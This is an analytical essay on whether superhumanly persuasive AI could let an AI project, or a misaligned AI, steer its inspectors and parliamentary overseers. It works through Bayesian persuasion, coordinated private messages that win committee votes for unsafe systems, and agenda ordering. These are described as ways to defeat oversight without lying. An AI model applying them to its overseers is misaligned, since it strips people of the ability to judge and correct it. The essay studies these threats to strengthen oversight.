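# Superhuman persuasion as a threat to inspectors and parliamentarians

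## The overseers, the organization and the argument

Superhuman persuasion means persuading people reliably better than the best human persuaders can under the same conditions. Researchers and AI developers have discussed since at least 2023 whether AI systems will acquire that ability. An organization that builds very capable AI, such as a joint international project, would probably answer to two groups of overseers: inspectors, who visit its sites and read its records, and members of parliaments or international assemblies, who vote on its budget and plans. Some worry that the organization could use a highly persuasive AI to shape what these overseers believe, what they discuss and how they vote, without telling them anything false.

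No experiment has yet tested a superhumanly persuasive AI on real inspectors or parliamentarians, so the arguments for and against the worry rest on evidence from related areas. This section begins with how overseers of technical bodies work now.

### What inspectors and parliamentarians do

An inspector has the narrow task of checking whether the facts match what the organization has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 it applied these checks, called safeguards, for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its staff use the state's own reports, their own findings, and other material such as satellite images and scientific papers. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, information from the state makes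 up "the great majority" of what the agency uses, while tips and data from third parties make up a very small part.

Inspectors compare a state's declarations with one another and with their own measurements, and they ask what is missing, since a declaration can be correct in every line and still omit an entire site. In 1991 the IAEA discovered a covert nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspectors should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021).

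Iran shows what happens when inspectors lose their main source of information. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors after the military attacks of June 2025, and Iran then stopped reporting on most of its facilities. A year later, the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, but could give no information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of the material. The agency asked for access to the complex but did not get it. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) notes that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material it had been unable to verify. Iran is an example of inspectors' dependence on the party they inspect, though, rather than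 of persuasion. An organization that wanted to persuade its inspectors would more likely give them plenty of information.

Parliamentarians have a wider job than inspectors. They set agendas, question officials, vote on budgets, and approve or block what a body wants to do. The European Parliament does this for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France. The EU pays 45.4% of the construction cost through an agency called Fusion for Energy. Each year Parliament votes on "discharge", its formal approval of how the agency spent its budget.

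The European Parliament's *Report on discharge in respect of the implementation of the budget* (2024) gives a good idea of where members get their knowledge. It draws on the agency's accounts, its annual activity report and the work of the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. The rapporteur, the member responsible for the report, declared input only from the Court. Members noted that the agency's estimate of the total cost of its ITER obligations, 19.1 billion euros, was still based on assumptions from 2016. They could see that it was out of date, but a better estimate had to wait until the project finished its new plan. Much of the sharpest criticism, including that of weak contract management, came through the Court, whose auditors had gone through the agency's papers. One of the few items from any other source is a letter from trade unions about management problems.

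The committee backed the report by 16 votes to 5, and the full chamber granted discharge by 555 to 24, with 18 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *2022 discharge*. In April 2016, however, the same committee voted unanimously against recommending discharge for the ITER budget line, citing cost overruns, delays and mismanagement, according to EU Reporter's *MEPs refuse to sign off on budget for ITER nuclear fusion project* (2016). Between votes, members also meet ITER representatives in person, and the persuasion that takes place there is ordinary and generally accepted. ITER's *EU delegation* describes a visit at which the director-general told European lawmakers that ITER was training the future fusion workforce and sharing expertise with private companies.

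International assemblies can be in a weaker position than a standing parliament. The police agency Europol answers to a Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group, which the European Parliament and the national parliaments set up together and which meets twice a year (European Parliament, *Europol Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group*). At the group's 17th meeting, Europol's executive director and the chair of its management board gave presentations. *Parliamentary control of Europol* (2018) points out that EU law explicitly gives the European Parliament, but not the joint group, access to sensitive Europol information. An assembly set up to watch an international AI project might well resemble this group more than the European Parliament.

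### An assembly votes on a training run

Suppose that an international AI project wants to train a model far larger than any it has trained. Under its charter, the training run needs approval by a simple majority of an assembly of 101 delegates sent by the member states' parliaments. Inspectors have visited the data centre and confirmed that the number of chips and the list of safety tests match the project's declaration. The project has sent the delegates a long safety report with a short summary, its director has briefed them, and an AI system that the project built answers their questions at any hour. On the eve of the debate, 48 delegates favour approval and 53 oppose it, so the run will go ahead if three opponents change their minds.

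### Persuading, misleading and lying

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by good reasons or bad ones. The director persuades when she explains a sound test result, and also when she flatters a committee chair. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion as any case where an AI system changes what its users believe. They do not require intent, because a system may change beliefs that its designers never meant to change. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, also includes capturing attention, building relationships and making some topics unpleasant to think about. This broader definition suits parliaments, where much depends on agenda control, the power over which proposals members consider, in what order and against what default.

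Lying is asserting what one believes to be false so that others will believe it. Misleading without lying is producing a false or lopsided belief by selecting, framing or timing true statements. Either counts as deception if the speaker intends the false belief. Manipulation, which may or may not involve deception, is persuasion that bypasses a person's judgement, for example through flattery, fear or fatigue. It can leave the person with a belief that happens to be true.

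In the assembly's case, the summary might list twelve safety tests that earlier models passed and leave a thirteenth, with a worrying result, to page 340 of the annex. Every sentence in the summary would be true, but a delegate who read nothing else would be misled about the test results.

Some readers seem to have misunderstood a real figure from the ITER fusion project. ITER aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts injected to heat the plasma, and it says in the same passage that the machine will not generate electricity. *Public Communications by Fusion Representatives*, published by New Energy Times, an outlet that campaigns on this issue, contends that the public, journalists and government officials all took the 500 megawatts for the output of the whole reactor, whose net output it estimates at about zero. The outlet also quotes a director of Fusion for Energy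 on the need to make clear that the tenfold gain applies only to the plasma, so people close to the project knew about the risk. None of this proves an intention to mislead, but a parliamentarian who misread the figure would still have voted with a mistaken idea of what the money was for.

Burtell and Woodside borrow from earlier work a distinction between two standards for honest AI. Narrow truthfulness forbids stating falsehoods, while broad truthfulness also forbids misleading people with true statements. They think broad truthfulness is probably more desirable and narrow truthfulness more feasible. An AI that met only the narrow standard could write the project's summary as it stands.

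### What "superhuman" is measured against

The term "superhuman" implies a comparison with humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with laypeople, the best performers in an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, some of them world champions. The AI systems changed opinions more than any of these groups did. This meets the definition of superhuman persuasion for one setting, a typed conversation of about 15 minutes between strangers.

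Much depends on what "under the same conditions" means. When the researchers held the AI to human typing speed and message length, its lead over coached debaters vanished. An assembly should count speed as part of the AI's skill rather than as an unfair advantage, because the project's AI will write as fast as it can unless a rule prevents it.

Linch instead uses a scale with four levels: the median person, the median professional at his or her own task, the human peak (Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy), and superhuman persuasion, which is meaningfully better than that peak in several important ways. In autumn 2026, Linch's best guess was that AI stood between the median person and the median professional, because its visible effects in the world looked much smaller than the laboratory results would suggest. The two assessments are compatible, since Linch is judging a range of abilities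 and the experiments tested one of them. Neither compares AI with a lobbyist or a director who has known the committee chair for ten years, which is the comparison that matters most for oversight. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

### The argument in numbered steps

Burtell and Woodside were early to warn that highly persuasive AI systems, if they were everywhere, could contribute to a loss of human control. They pointed out that an AI can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, does not tire, and can adjust its message using all its other conversations. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues mention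 that an AI with misaligned objectives could sway the people who audit it.

1. Overseers depend on the organization for much of their information.
2. The organization has an AI that persuades better than any human.
3. True statements are enough to move the overseers, so the AI does not need to lie.
4. The overseers do not notice the influence, or they notice it and cannot correct for it.
5. Formal oversight therefore continues, with its inspections, hearings and votes, while the organization shapes the judgement behind them.

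The argument also needs two unlisted premises. Somebody (the organization's leaders or the AI itself) must want to influence the overseers, and the AI must be able to reach them, directly or through the documents and briefings it helps to write. Premise 2 may be stronger than necessary, because a merely competent persuader could sway overseers who depend heavily enough on one source.

Different kinds of evidence bear on each premise. The records of inspectorates and parliaments support premise 1 fairly well, though auditors and field measurements supply some of the most critical information. Experiments test premise 2. They usually report a percentage-point effect, which is the difference in average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who were exposed to the persuasion and people who were not. Both mathematical models and experiments bear on premise 3. In models of Bayesian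 persuasion, a sender chooses which test to run and reports the result truthfully, but can still influence a rational decision-maker by moving her from a prior (the probability she gave a claim before seeing the result) to a posterior (the probability she gives it afterwards). In the experiments, researchers check how many of an AI's claims are true and measure information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation or message.

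Premise 4 is the hardest to settle. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, but they were members of the public in an online study, without staff, auditors or a week to think. Field studies of legislators and inspectors are closer to the real situation, as are tests of adversarial briefings, in which a second party, rewarded for finding faults, responds to the organization's case before the overseers decide. The best evidence for step 5 comes from historical cases in which overseers continued to carry out formal oversight after adopting the views of the body they were checking.

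### Three views of the danger

Some people think that a small edge over human persuaders is already enough. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that a close election can go to the campaign that shifts opinion most effectively. An assembly split 48 to 53 is like a close election with very few voters. The AI can talk to each delegate separately, for as long as the delegate likes, and it can also prepare for next year's vote. But this argument depends heavily on the split being close. With 30 delegates in favour and 71 against, a small edge changes nothing, and it is unclear how many delegates are open to persuasion at all once their governments or parties have taken a position.

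Sceptics answer that there is a low natural limit to how persuasive anyone can be. In chess, greater skill keeps helping far beyond the level of a good amateur, while in noughts and crosses it stops helping almost at once, and the sceptics think persuasion is closer to noughts and crosses. They argue that listeners are unpredictable and resist once they sense that someone is trying to persuade them. Celebrated politicians mostly triumphed once, in circumstances that suited them, and good salespeople owe much of their success to finding willing buyers. People have also been persuading one another for as long as they have had language, so there may be less room for improvement than in mathematics. Burtell and Woodside, who take the danger seriously, add that an AI has no body language or first-hand experience, and that many people distrust new technology.

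The results with expert debaters are evidence against a very low limit on persuasion, at least in typed conversation. Sceptics can reply that the effects shrank greatly over the following months. That is less reassuring for an assembly than for a society, because a delegate only has to stay persuaded until the vote.

Another view is that the outcome depends mainly on how the overseeing body is set up. Hackenburg and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the consequences depend on who has access to the most persuasive systems, whom those systems target, and what safeguards or other frictions limit them. Delegates with their own technical staff, an independent auditor and a paid critic are better placed than delegates who learn about the training run only from the project's summary and chatbot, even if the AI is equally persuasive in both cases. But a critic may need AI as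 well. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when both sides of a contest use the most capable systems, the companies that build those systems gain leverage, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. In the assembly's case, the organization itself builds the systems, so delegates who want an AI to argue against the training run may have to borrow one from the project they are checking or use a weaker one.

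## Theory: how true reports can move a judge and a vote

Premise 3 was that true statements are enough to move the overseers. The mathematical case for it comes from models of Bayesian persuasion. These models leave out eloquence, flattery and fatigue, so they isolate what an organization can gain only by choosing which tests to run and whom to tell about the results.

### The prosecutor and the judge

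*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces its model with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if, after seeing the evidence, she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

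If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts in 30% of cases. He does best with something in between: an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. When the judge hears that the evidence points to guilt, Bayes' rule gives her a posterior of

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%,

which is just enough to convict. She hears this in 60% of cases, so she convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% of them are innocent. She also knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, and convicting is still a reasonable response to the evidence.

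The same numbers fit the approval of a training run. Suppose that a single overseer approves a run if she is at least 50% sure that the resulting system will be safe, and that she and the project both start at 30%. The project picks a test that passes every safe system and 3/7 of unsafe ones. Out of 100 proposals, the results on average are:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30 | 0 | 30 |
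| Unsafe | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The overseer approves 60 of the 100 proposals, and 30 of those 60 are unsafe. Without the test, she would have refused all 100 and been right about 70 of them. With it, she is right about the 30 safe systems she approves and the 40 unsafe ones she refuses, again 70 in total. The test has raised the project's approval rate from zero to 60% without improving her decisions.

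Nobody has lied to her, and the test does not mislead her, because she correctly thinks the odds are even after a pass. But the project could have run a better test. A rule against lying, or even misleading, would not have helped her.

### The highest possible approval rate

Write p for the overseer's prior, t for the threshold at which she approves (with p below t), and q for the probability that she approves. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule puts only one restriction on what a test can do to her beliefs: her possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is, must average out to her prior. Whenever she approves, her posterior is at least t. Whenever she refuses, it is at least zero. So p is at least q × t, and therefore

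q ≤ p/t.

The project reaches this limit with a test that leaves the overseer with confidence of exactly t that a system is safe if it passes, and certain that it is unsafe if it fails. Such a test passes every safe system and a share p(1 − t) / [t(1 − p)] of unsafe ones. If the prior p is 30% and the threshold t is 50%, that share is 3/7 and the approval rate is 60%. If the overseer raises her threshold to 90%, the project can get only 1 in 21 unsafe systems through, and the approval rate falls to 0.3/0.9, or 33%. She then approves about 3 unsafe systems per 100 proposals instead of 30.

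Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this limit applies not only to tests but to any other form of communication with the same rational receiver, including unverifiable talk and selective disclosure of facts. If an ideally rational overseer has a prior of 30% and a threshold of 90%, no AI, however skilled, could win her approval more than a third of the time. To do better, an AI would have to lower her threshold or exploit mistakes in her reasoning, and only experiments on people can show how easy that is.

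The result changes if the overseer already trusts the organization enough that her prior is above her threshold. She then approves by default, so an informative test can only reduce the project's chance of approval. This gives the project a reason to run weak tests or none.

### From one judge to a committee

*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) moves the problem to a committee of three, where two votes pass a proposal. Its example is a ban on cars on certain days, but the numbers are the same as for the training run. Every member has a prior of 30% and votes yes if her belief reaches 50%. For now, each member votes only on her own message, without considering how the others will vote.

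If the project reports one test result publicly, all three members reach the same posterior and the committee behaves like the single judge, approving 60% of the time. The project does slightly worse if it runs a separate test for each member, with the same error rates, and reports each result privately. When the system is unsafe, the chance that at least two members receive a "yes" is 3 × (3/7)² × 4/7 + (3/7)³, or about 0.39, so the approval rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.39, or about 58%.

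The project does much better if it coordinates the private messages. When the system is safe, all three members receive a "yes". When it is unsafe, then with probability 9/14, or 0.643, the project sends a "yes" to two members picked at random and a "no" to the third. Otherwise all three receive a "no". An individual member's chance of a "yes" about an unsafe system is 9/14 × 2/3 = 3/7, exactly what the judge faced, so a "yes" takes her to 50% and she votes for the proposal. The committee's approval rate is

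0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 75%.

The extra 15 points arise because the coordinated messages send a false "yes" to only two of the three members at a time, which is enough to win the vote. Bayes' rule limits how often each member can receive a false "yes". A public report sends it to all three at once, so an unsafe system passes less often within the same limit.

The same reasoning gives a general formula for n members of whom k must vote yes. In the unsafe case, the project sends a "yes" to exactly k members with probability r, so each member's chance of receiving one is r × k/n. That chance can be at most p/(1 − p) when the threshold is 50%. At this maximum, adding the safe case gives an overall approval rate of p × (n + k)/k, capped at 100%. The table applies the formula to a prior of 30%. Its last column is for members who do think about how the others will vote, a case discussed below.

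| Members and votes needed | Public report | Private messages | Private messages, strategic members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members, 2 votes | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 15 members, 8 votes | 60% | 86% | 80% |
| 101 members, 51 votes | 60% | 89% | 88% |
| Very large body, simple majority | 60% | close to 90% | close to 90% |
| Any size, unanimity | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Private messages lose their advantage under unanimity because the project needs every vote. They also help only slightly if members want to be very sure before voting yes. If each member must be 90% sure, the 101-member body approves about 37% of the time with private messages, compared with 33% with a public report.

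A close split changes this a great deal. In the assembly of the previous section, 48 of 101 delegates already favoured the training run, so the project needed three of the 53 opponents. Suppose the 48 will always vote yes and the 53 each have a prior of 30% that the system is safe. When the system is unsafe, the project can send a "yes" to three random opponents and a "no" to the other 50. Each opponent then has only a 3 in 53 chance of receiving a false "yes", so one who receives a "yes" is right to be about 88% sure that the system is safe. The run wins approval every time. Even if opponents demand 90% certainty, it wins about 89% of the time. However, whenever the system is unsafe, at least 50 delegates hold a message that proves it.

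### When a public report serves the sender best

A project that can choose between public and private messages will not always prefer private ones. *Information design for weighted voting* (Kerman and Tenev, 2024) studies bodies whose members may have unequal numbers of votes. If members vote on their own message alone, a public report is the sender's best choice exactly when some member has a veto. Nothing passes without the veto holder's vote, so the sender cannot spread the false "yes" messages around the committee. It can win a false "yes" from the whole body only as often as it can send one to the veto holder. The result also holds when members have different priors.

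The United Nations Security Council illustrates both cases. Substantive and procedural decisions both need nine of the fifteen votes, but the five permanent members can veto only substantive ones. With the priors and thresholds used above, a lobbyist could get a substantive proposal passed 60% of the time, with or without private messages, and a procedural one 80% of the time.

Kerman and Tenev also show that small transfers of voting power can matter. In one of their examples, five shareholders hold 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, a proposal needs four votes to pass, and the prior is one third. The chief executive can get a proposal through 11 times out of 12. If one of the small shareholders sells to the largest, who then holds four votes and decides alone, the success rate drops to two thirds. In other examples, however, spreading votes more equally lowers the success rate. When the holdings change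 from 3, 2, 1 and 1 to 2, 2, 2 and 1, it falls from 8/9 to 5/6.

A public report can have more influence than the 60% in the table suggests if members disagree about what they want. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that a politician can then design a public test so that different results win over different majorities. Under simple majority rule, her influence may leave most voters worse off. Ensuring that every member hears the same thing therefore does not fully protect an assembly.

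### Members who think about when their vote counts

A calculating member would consider when her vote changes the outcome. In the three-member scheme, all three members receive a "yes" message if the system is safe, so no single vote is decisive. If the system is unsafe and she has received a "yes", exactly one of her colleagues has received one too, and her vote decides the outcome. Her yes vote therefore matters only when it approves an unsafe system, so she should vote no. Economists call this the swing voter's curse, and it means the 75% result no longer holds.

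The project can repair the scheme by sending its false "yes" to one member more than it needs, so that no single vote is decisive. In a committee of three, everyone then gets the same message, which brings the approval rate back to 60%. In a large body, the extra message barely changes the approval rate, as the last column of the table shows. However, the repair relies on members following their messages because their own votes make no difference either way, which is a weak motive.

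When members' votes depend on one another, the same messages can lead to several equilibria, or voting patterns in which no member would gain by changing only her own vote. Kerman, Herings and Karos point out in the published version of *Persuading sincere and strategic voters* (2023) that the sender's best equilibrium is one in which everybody votes yes regardless of the message. They set it aside as unappealing and look for equilibria in which members vote for what they believe.

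Other economists have found schemes that give strategic members a positive reason to follow bad advice. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2024) describes one. In a committee of three, the project advises all three members to vote yes in 99 cases out of 100, whether or not the system is safe. In the remaining case it gives correct advice to two members picked at random and wrong advice to the third. The members know these odds. A member's vote matters only if her two colleagues disagree. If they follow their advice, they disagree only in the remaining case, when one of them has the wrong advice and hers must therefore be correct. Her advice is right whenever her vote matters, so she follows it. The committee approves more than 99% of the time, even though each member's estimate of the chance that the system is safe has barely moved from 30%.

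This scheme requires the project to know what each member wants and what she already knows. The main result of Heese and Lauermann (2025), published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, removes that requirement. Their voters differ in how sure they need to be that a proposal is good before they approve it, some always vote the same way, and each has a little private information about the proposal's quality. Without outside messages, a large electorate of this kind almost always decides correctly, because the voters' private information adds up. Neither a public message nor independent private messages can change that, but coordinated private messages can bring about any outcome in some equilibrium, with a probability close to 1. The sender could even get voters to approve every bad proposal and reject every good one.

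Suppose a project wants its system approved whether or not it is safe. Almost always, it tells all the delegates truthfully whether the system is safe. In a small fraction of cases it sends nearly everyone an empty message instead, and if the system is safe, a few delegates receive the message "unsafe". This error is built into the test and the delegates know its odds, so the project isn't lying. A delegate who receives "unsafe" reasons that her vote counts only in a tie. A tie is very unlikely when all the delegates have received the same accurate message, because they vote alike. Delegates with empty messages rely on their own limited information and split much more evenly. So if her vote counts, she is probably in one of the rare cases, where "unsafe" is sent only about safe systems. She therefore votes yes, and so do nearly all the others with the same message. As a result, the assembly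 approves an unsafe system even after the project has truthfully told every delegate that it is unsafe.

The effect also occurs in small committees. A 2021 draft of the paper reported that it works with as few as 15 members, and the 2024 version lowers that to 11. In the 11-member example, the prior probability that approval is right is one third, each member's private information is correct two thirds of the time, and the members' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The committee approves more than 93% of the time. In another example, with 199 voters and somewhat different messages, 40% of the voters don't consider when their vote would decide the outcome, and the sender still wins more than 99% of the time.

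It is hard to imagine a parliamentarian voting this way, because she would have to approve a system she is almost certain is unsafe, on the grounds that her vote matters only in the unlikely event that the system is safe. She would also have to defend her vote to her party and constituents, whether or not it was decisive. The evidence on how people vote is mixed. Kerman and Tenev cite a long list of experiments and elections in which people voted for what they believed, while Heese and Lauermann cite some evidence of strategic voting among shareholders and in laboratory elections. For a real assembly, the figures for members who vote on their own message are probably the better guide. Heese and Lauermann's result is more useful as a warning that rationality and private information do not by themselves protect a voting body.

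### What the results assume, and what better AI would change

**Commitment to a test.** In the basic model, the overseer knows which test the sender chose and can rely on an honest report of the result. In support of this assumption, Kamenica and Gentzkow mention the duty of American prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and the public registers in which medical researchers must enter a trial before they enrol anyone. The model still works if the sender can withhold results, provided that the overseer knows which test took place and can verify whatever the sender shows her, because she will draw her own conclusions from silence.

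If the sender can tamper with the report, persuasion may fail altogether. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) studied a sender who commissions a study and can influence the report with some probability. They found that raising this probability can cause a sudden drop in the sender's success and can benefit the receiver. In the training run example, suppose the project can turn any result into a pass with probability x. As long as x is below 3/7, the project can make up for the lost trust by commissioning a stricter test, and the approval rate stays at 60%. Above 3/7, the overseer's posterior after a pass stays below 50% even with a perfect test, so she never approves.

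Inspectors who certify that the project ran its declared tests and reported them honestly therefore create the trust that this kind of persuasion needs. Certification is still worthwhile, but it protects overseers much less if the project still chooses the tests. Better AI would not make the project's promises more credible, and a chatbot that writes a new answer for each delegate may make them less credible, because delegates cannot tell what rule it uses to decide what to mention. Heese and Lauermann's scheme is an exception that needs little credibility, because in a large electorate it works even if the sender is only slightly likely to follow the announced rule.

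The example assumes that the prosecutor knows the judge's prior and her threshold for convicting. His test leaves her at exactly 50%, so if she secretly requires 51%, he never gets a conviction. A project that is unsure of its overseer's threshold has to leave a margin. Suppose her threshold is equally likely to be 50% or 60%. The project does best to design its test for 60%, which gives an approval rate of 50%. If it could learn her threshold first, its approval rate would average 55%. An AI that had read all her speeches and talked with her for hours could probably supply that knowledge, but in this example the gain is only five percentage points. The gain would be larger for schemes that depend on knowing a whole committee. The voting rule can also affect how much a sender should reveal. According to *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022), a sender who cannot see voters' preferences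 and is limited to public messages does best to reveal more when the number of votes needed rises or the electorate shrinks, under certain conditions on how preferences vary.

**Unlimited choice of tests.** In their 2009 working paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow state that the prosecutor can choose any investigation whatsoever. A real project can choose only among the safety tests that exist, with the error rates they have. If the best available test passes every safe system and half of the unsafe ones, a pass raises the overseer's belief that the system is safe from 30% to only 46%, and no weaker test would raise it to 50%. Better AI could do more to make this assumption realistic than any of the model's others. It could design many more tests, predict how safe and unsafe systems would do on each, and pick the one that passes as many unsafe systems as the overseer will tolerate. The project loses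 this advantage if someone else chooses the test.

**Members who do not compare messages.** In the coordinated schemes for members who vote on their own message, a "no" goes out only when the system is unsafe. If one member shows her "no" to the others, they all learn that the system is unsafe, and the approval rate falls to 30%, half of what a public report would have achieved. Heese and Lauermann's messages would also reveal the truth almost every time if delegates pooled them. They add that members with different aims may not be candid with one another, so talk in a small committee would constrain the sender but not necessarily defeat it. Better AI cannot stop delegates from talking, but it might make their messages harder to compare, because real messages would be long conversations that stress different facts. Two delegates could discuss them over lunch without noticing that only one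 had heard about a failed test.

**A choice among equilibria.** Heese and Lauermann prove that their messages also allow an equilibrium in which a large electorate decides correctly. They give some reasons to expect the bad equilibrium instead, including that it survives small changes in how other voters behave. An assembly that discussed the matter beforehand might still settle on the good one. An AI that talks to every delegate might influence what each expects the others to do, but these models do not include that kind of persuasion, so they cannot be used to estimate how well it would work.

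**Control over the evidence.** The prosecutor produces all the evidence in the case, and Kamenica and Gentzkow note that an unexpected witness would upset his plan. An opponent who runs its own tests, as in an adversarial briefing, could do the same. Inspectors are in a better position than the judge because they take their own measurements, but a weak check may help less than expected. Suppose an inspector's test passes every safe system and catches half of the unsafe ones, and the project knows this. The project can switch to a laxer test that passes 6/7 of unsafe systems. Half of those also get past the inspector, so 3/7 of unsafe systems are approved, the same share as before, and the approval rate is still 60%. Her test lowers the approval rate only if it catches more than 4/7 of unsafe systems.

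## Theory and laboratory tests: shaping the agenda

An organization with agenda control may be able to change what an assembly decides without changing any member's beliefs or preferences. The order of voting can change the result once there are three options, but not when there are only two.

### The option that enters last

In the assembly of the first section, 48 delegates favour the training run and 53 oppose it, so a straight vote stops it. Suppose that someone adds a smaller run as a third option, and that the delegates rank the three as follows:

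| Faction | Delegates | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 48 | A: full run | B: smaller run | C: no run |
| Moderates | 27 | B: smaller run | C: no run | A: full run |
| All-or-nothing | 26 | C: no run | A: full run | B: smaller run |

The all-or-nothing delegates would rather wait, but they think a smaller run would waste money.

Nobody has changed sides on the original question, and 53 of the 101 delegates still prefer no run (C) to the full run (A). But 74 prefer A to B and 75 prefer B to C, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the assembly votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whichever option enters last wins. The project therefore gets its full run only if the assembly starts with B against C. B wins by 75 to 26 and then loses to A by 74 to 27. If C enters last, A beats B and then loses to C. If B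 enters last, C beats A and then loses to B.

Anyone who knows the rankings can easily find the right order, since ten options allow about 1.8 million orders, which an ordinary computer can search quickly. Better AI would help more with working out the rankings, and it could also look for a third option that splits the opponents.

### What a bad default is worth

Even a proposer with a single proposal has some power if nobody else can make one. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body that wants the largest budget it can get and makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they reject it, a default fixed by law applies. Suppose the median delegate wants to give the project 100 million euros and dislikes any other sum in proportion to its distance from 100 million. She will accept up to 120 million if the default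 is 80 million, and up to 200 million if it is zero.

Romer and Rosenthal also give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a new one even though every one of them would have preferred a cheaper one.

A charter that closes the project unless the assembly renews its budget every year might therefore be less strict than it looks. If most delegates want the project to continue in some form, the threat of closure helps the project. Romer and Rosenthal made the same objection to plans in the US Congress to review federal programmes every five years, starting from a budget of zero. They expected a default above zero to control spending better for programmes that a majority wanted to keep. A training run is different if most delegates are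 content with the default of no run, because the proposer then has nothing to threaten them with.

The model assumes that the proposer knows what the voters want. If the project knew only that the median delegate's preferred budget lay somewhere between 80 and 100 million, and the default was zero, the most it could safely ask for would be 160 million. An AI that had worked out her exact preference could raise that by as much as 40 million.

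### The flying club

The best-known test of agenda control outside a laboratory took place in a large flying club that was about to choose the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) reports that earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. Two members, Michael Levine and Charles Plott, had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They arranged the decision as a series of votes between groups of options, and the club chose a fleet they favoured.

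The way options are grouped in a vote can defeat one that would beat each of the others head to head. Suppose 40 delegates in an assembly prefer the full run, then the smaller run, then no run; 21 prefer the smaller run, then the full run, then no run; and 40 prefer no run, then the smaller run, then the full run. The smaller run would beat either alternative by 61 to 40. But suppose the delegates must first vote on whether to accept the smaller run or go on to choose between the full run and no run. If they all vote for the side that contains their favourite, they reject the smaller run by 80 to 21. The full run then beats no run by 61 to 40.

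The designer has to guess how people choose between groups. If these delegates instead voted to avoid their least favourite option, all 101 would pick the smaller run at once. Plott and Levine allowed for such differences by assigning each voter some probability of following each of several decision rules.

Plott and Levine also ran several series of laboratory experiments, which they say indicate that the club's decision was no accident. In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, the working paper behind the 1977 and 1978 articles, Levine and Plott (1975) called the agenda's influence systematic enough to model mathematically. But they claimed that an agenda alone can control a decision only within "a range of circumstances" whose boundaries they did not yet know. The club is also a single case, reported by the people who designed the agenda.

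Other experiments suggest some limits on the power of agenda-setting. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* reports that when one option would beat every other in a straight vote, committees working under ordinary majority rule usually choose it, but that such an option usually does not exist. In *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, Kormendi and Plott (1980) found that theory predicted committees' choices fairly well under both simple majority procedures and closed rules, which restrict amendments.

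Agenda control can matter in the laboratory even where standard theory predicts it should not. Fischbacher and Schudy (2020), in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, had committees of three vote separately on three proposals. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the other two, so purely selfish members would reject all three, whatever the order. But members supported early proposals in the hope that others would return the favour. Chairs who could set the order tended to put their own proposals early, and they benefited from this, especially when members could see how the others had voted. The participants were students playing for small sums, but many parliamentary votes are also public, and parliamentarians have far more opportunities to return favours.

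### Delegates who look ahead

The trick with the full run fails if the moderates vote strategically. They rank the smaller run first, but they can foresee that it will lose to the full run in the second vote. If they vote for "no run" in the first vote instead, "no run" wins by 53 to 48 and then beats the full run by the same margin. But nearly all of them have to do this. If even three of the 27 moderates vote for their favourite, the smaller run wins the first vote by 51 to 50 and then loses to the full run.

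A project that expects strategic voting can change the order, so that delegates choose first between the full run and "no run", and then between the winner and the smaller run. The all-or-nothing delegates like the smaller run least and foresee that it would beat "no run" in the second vote, so they vote for the full run in the first. The full run wins both votes by 74 to 27. But if the delegates don't vote strategically after all, this order produces the smaller run, so the project again gains from predicting how they will behave.

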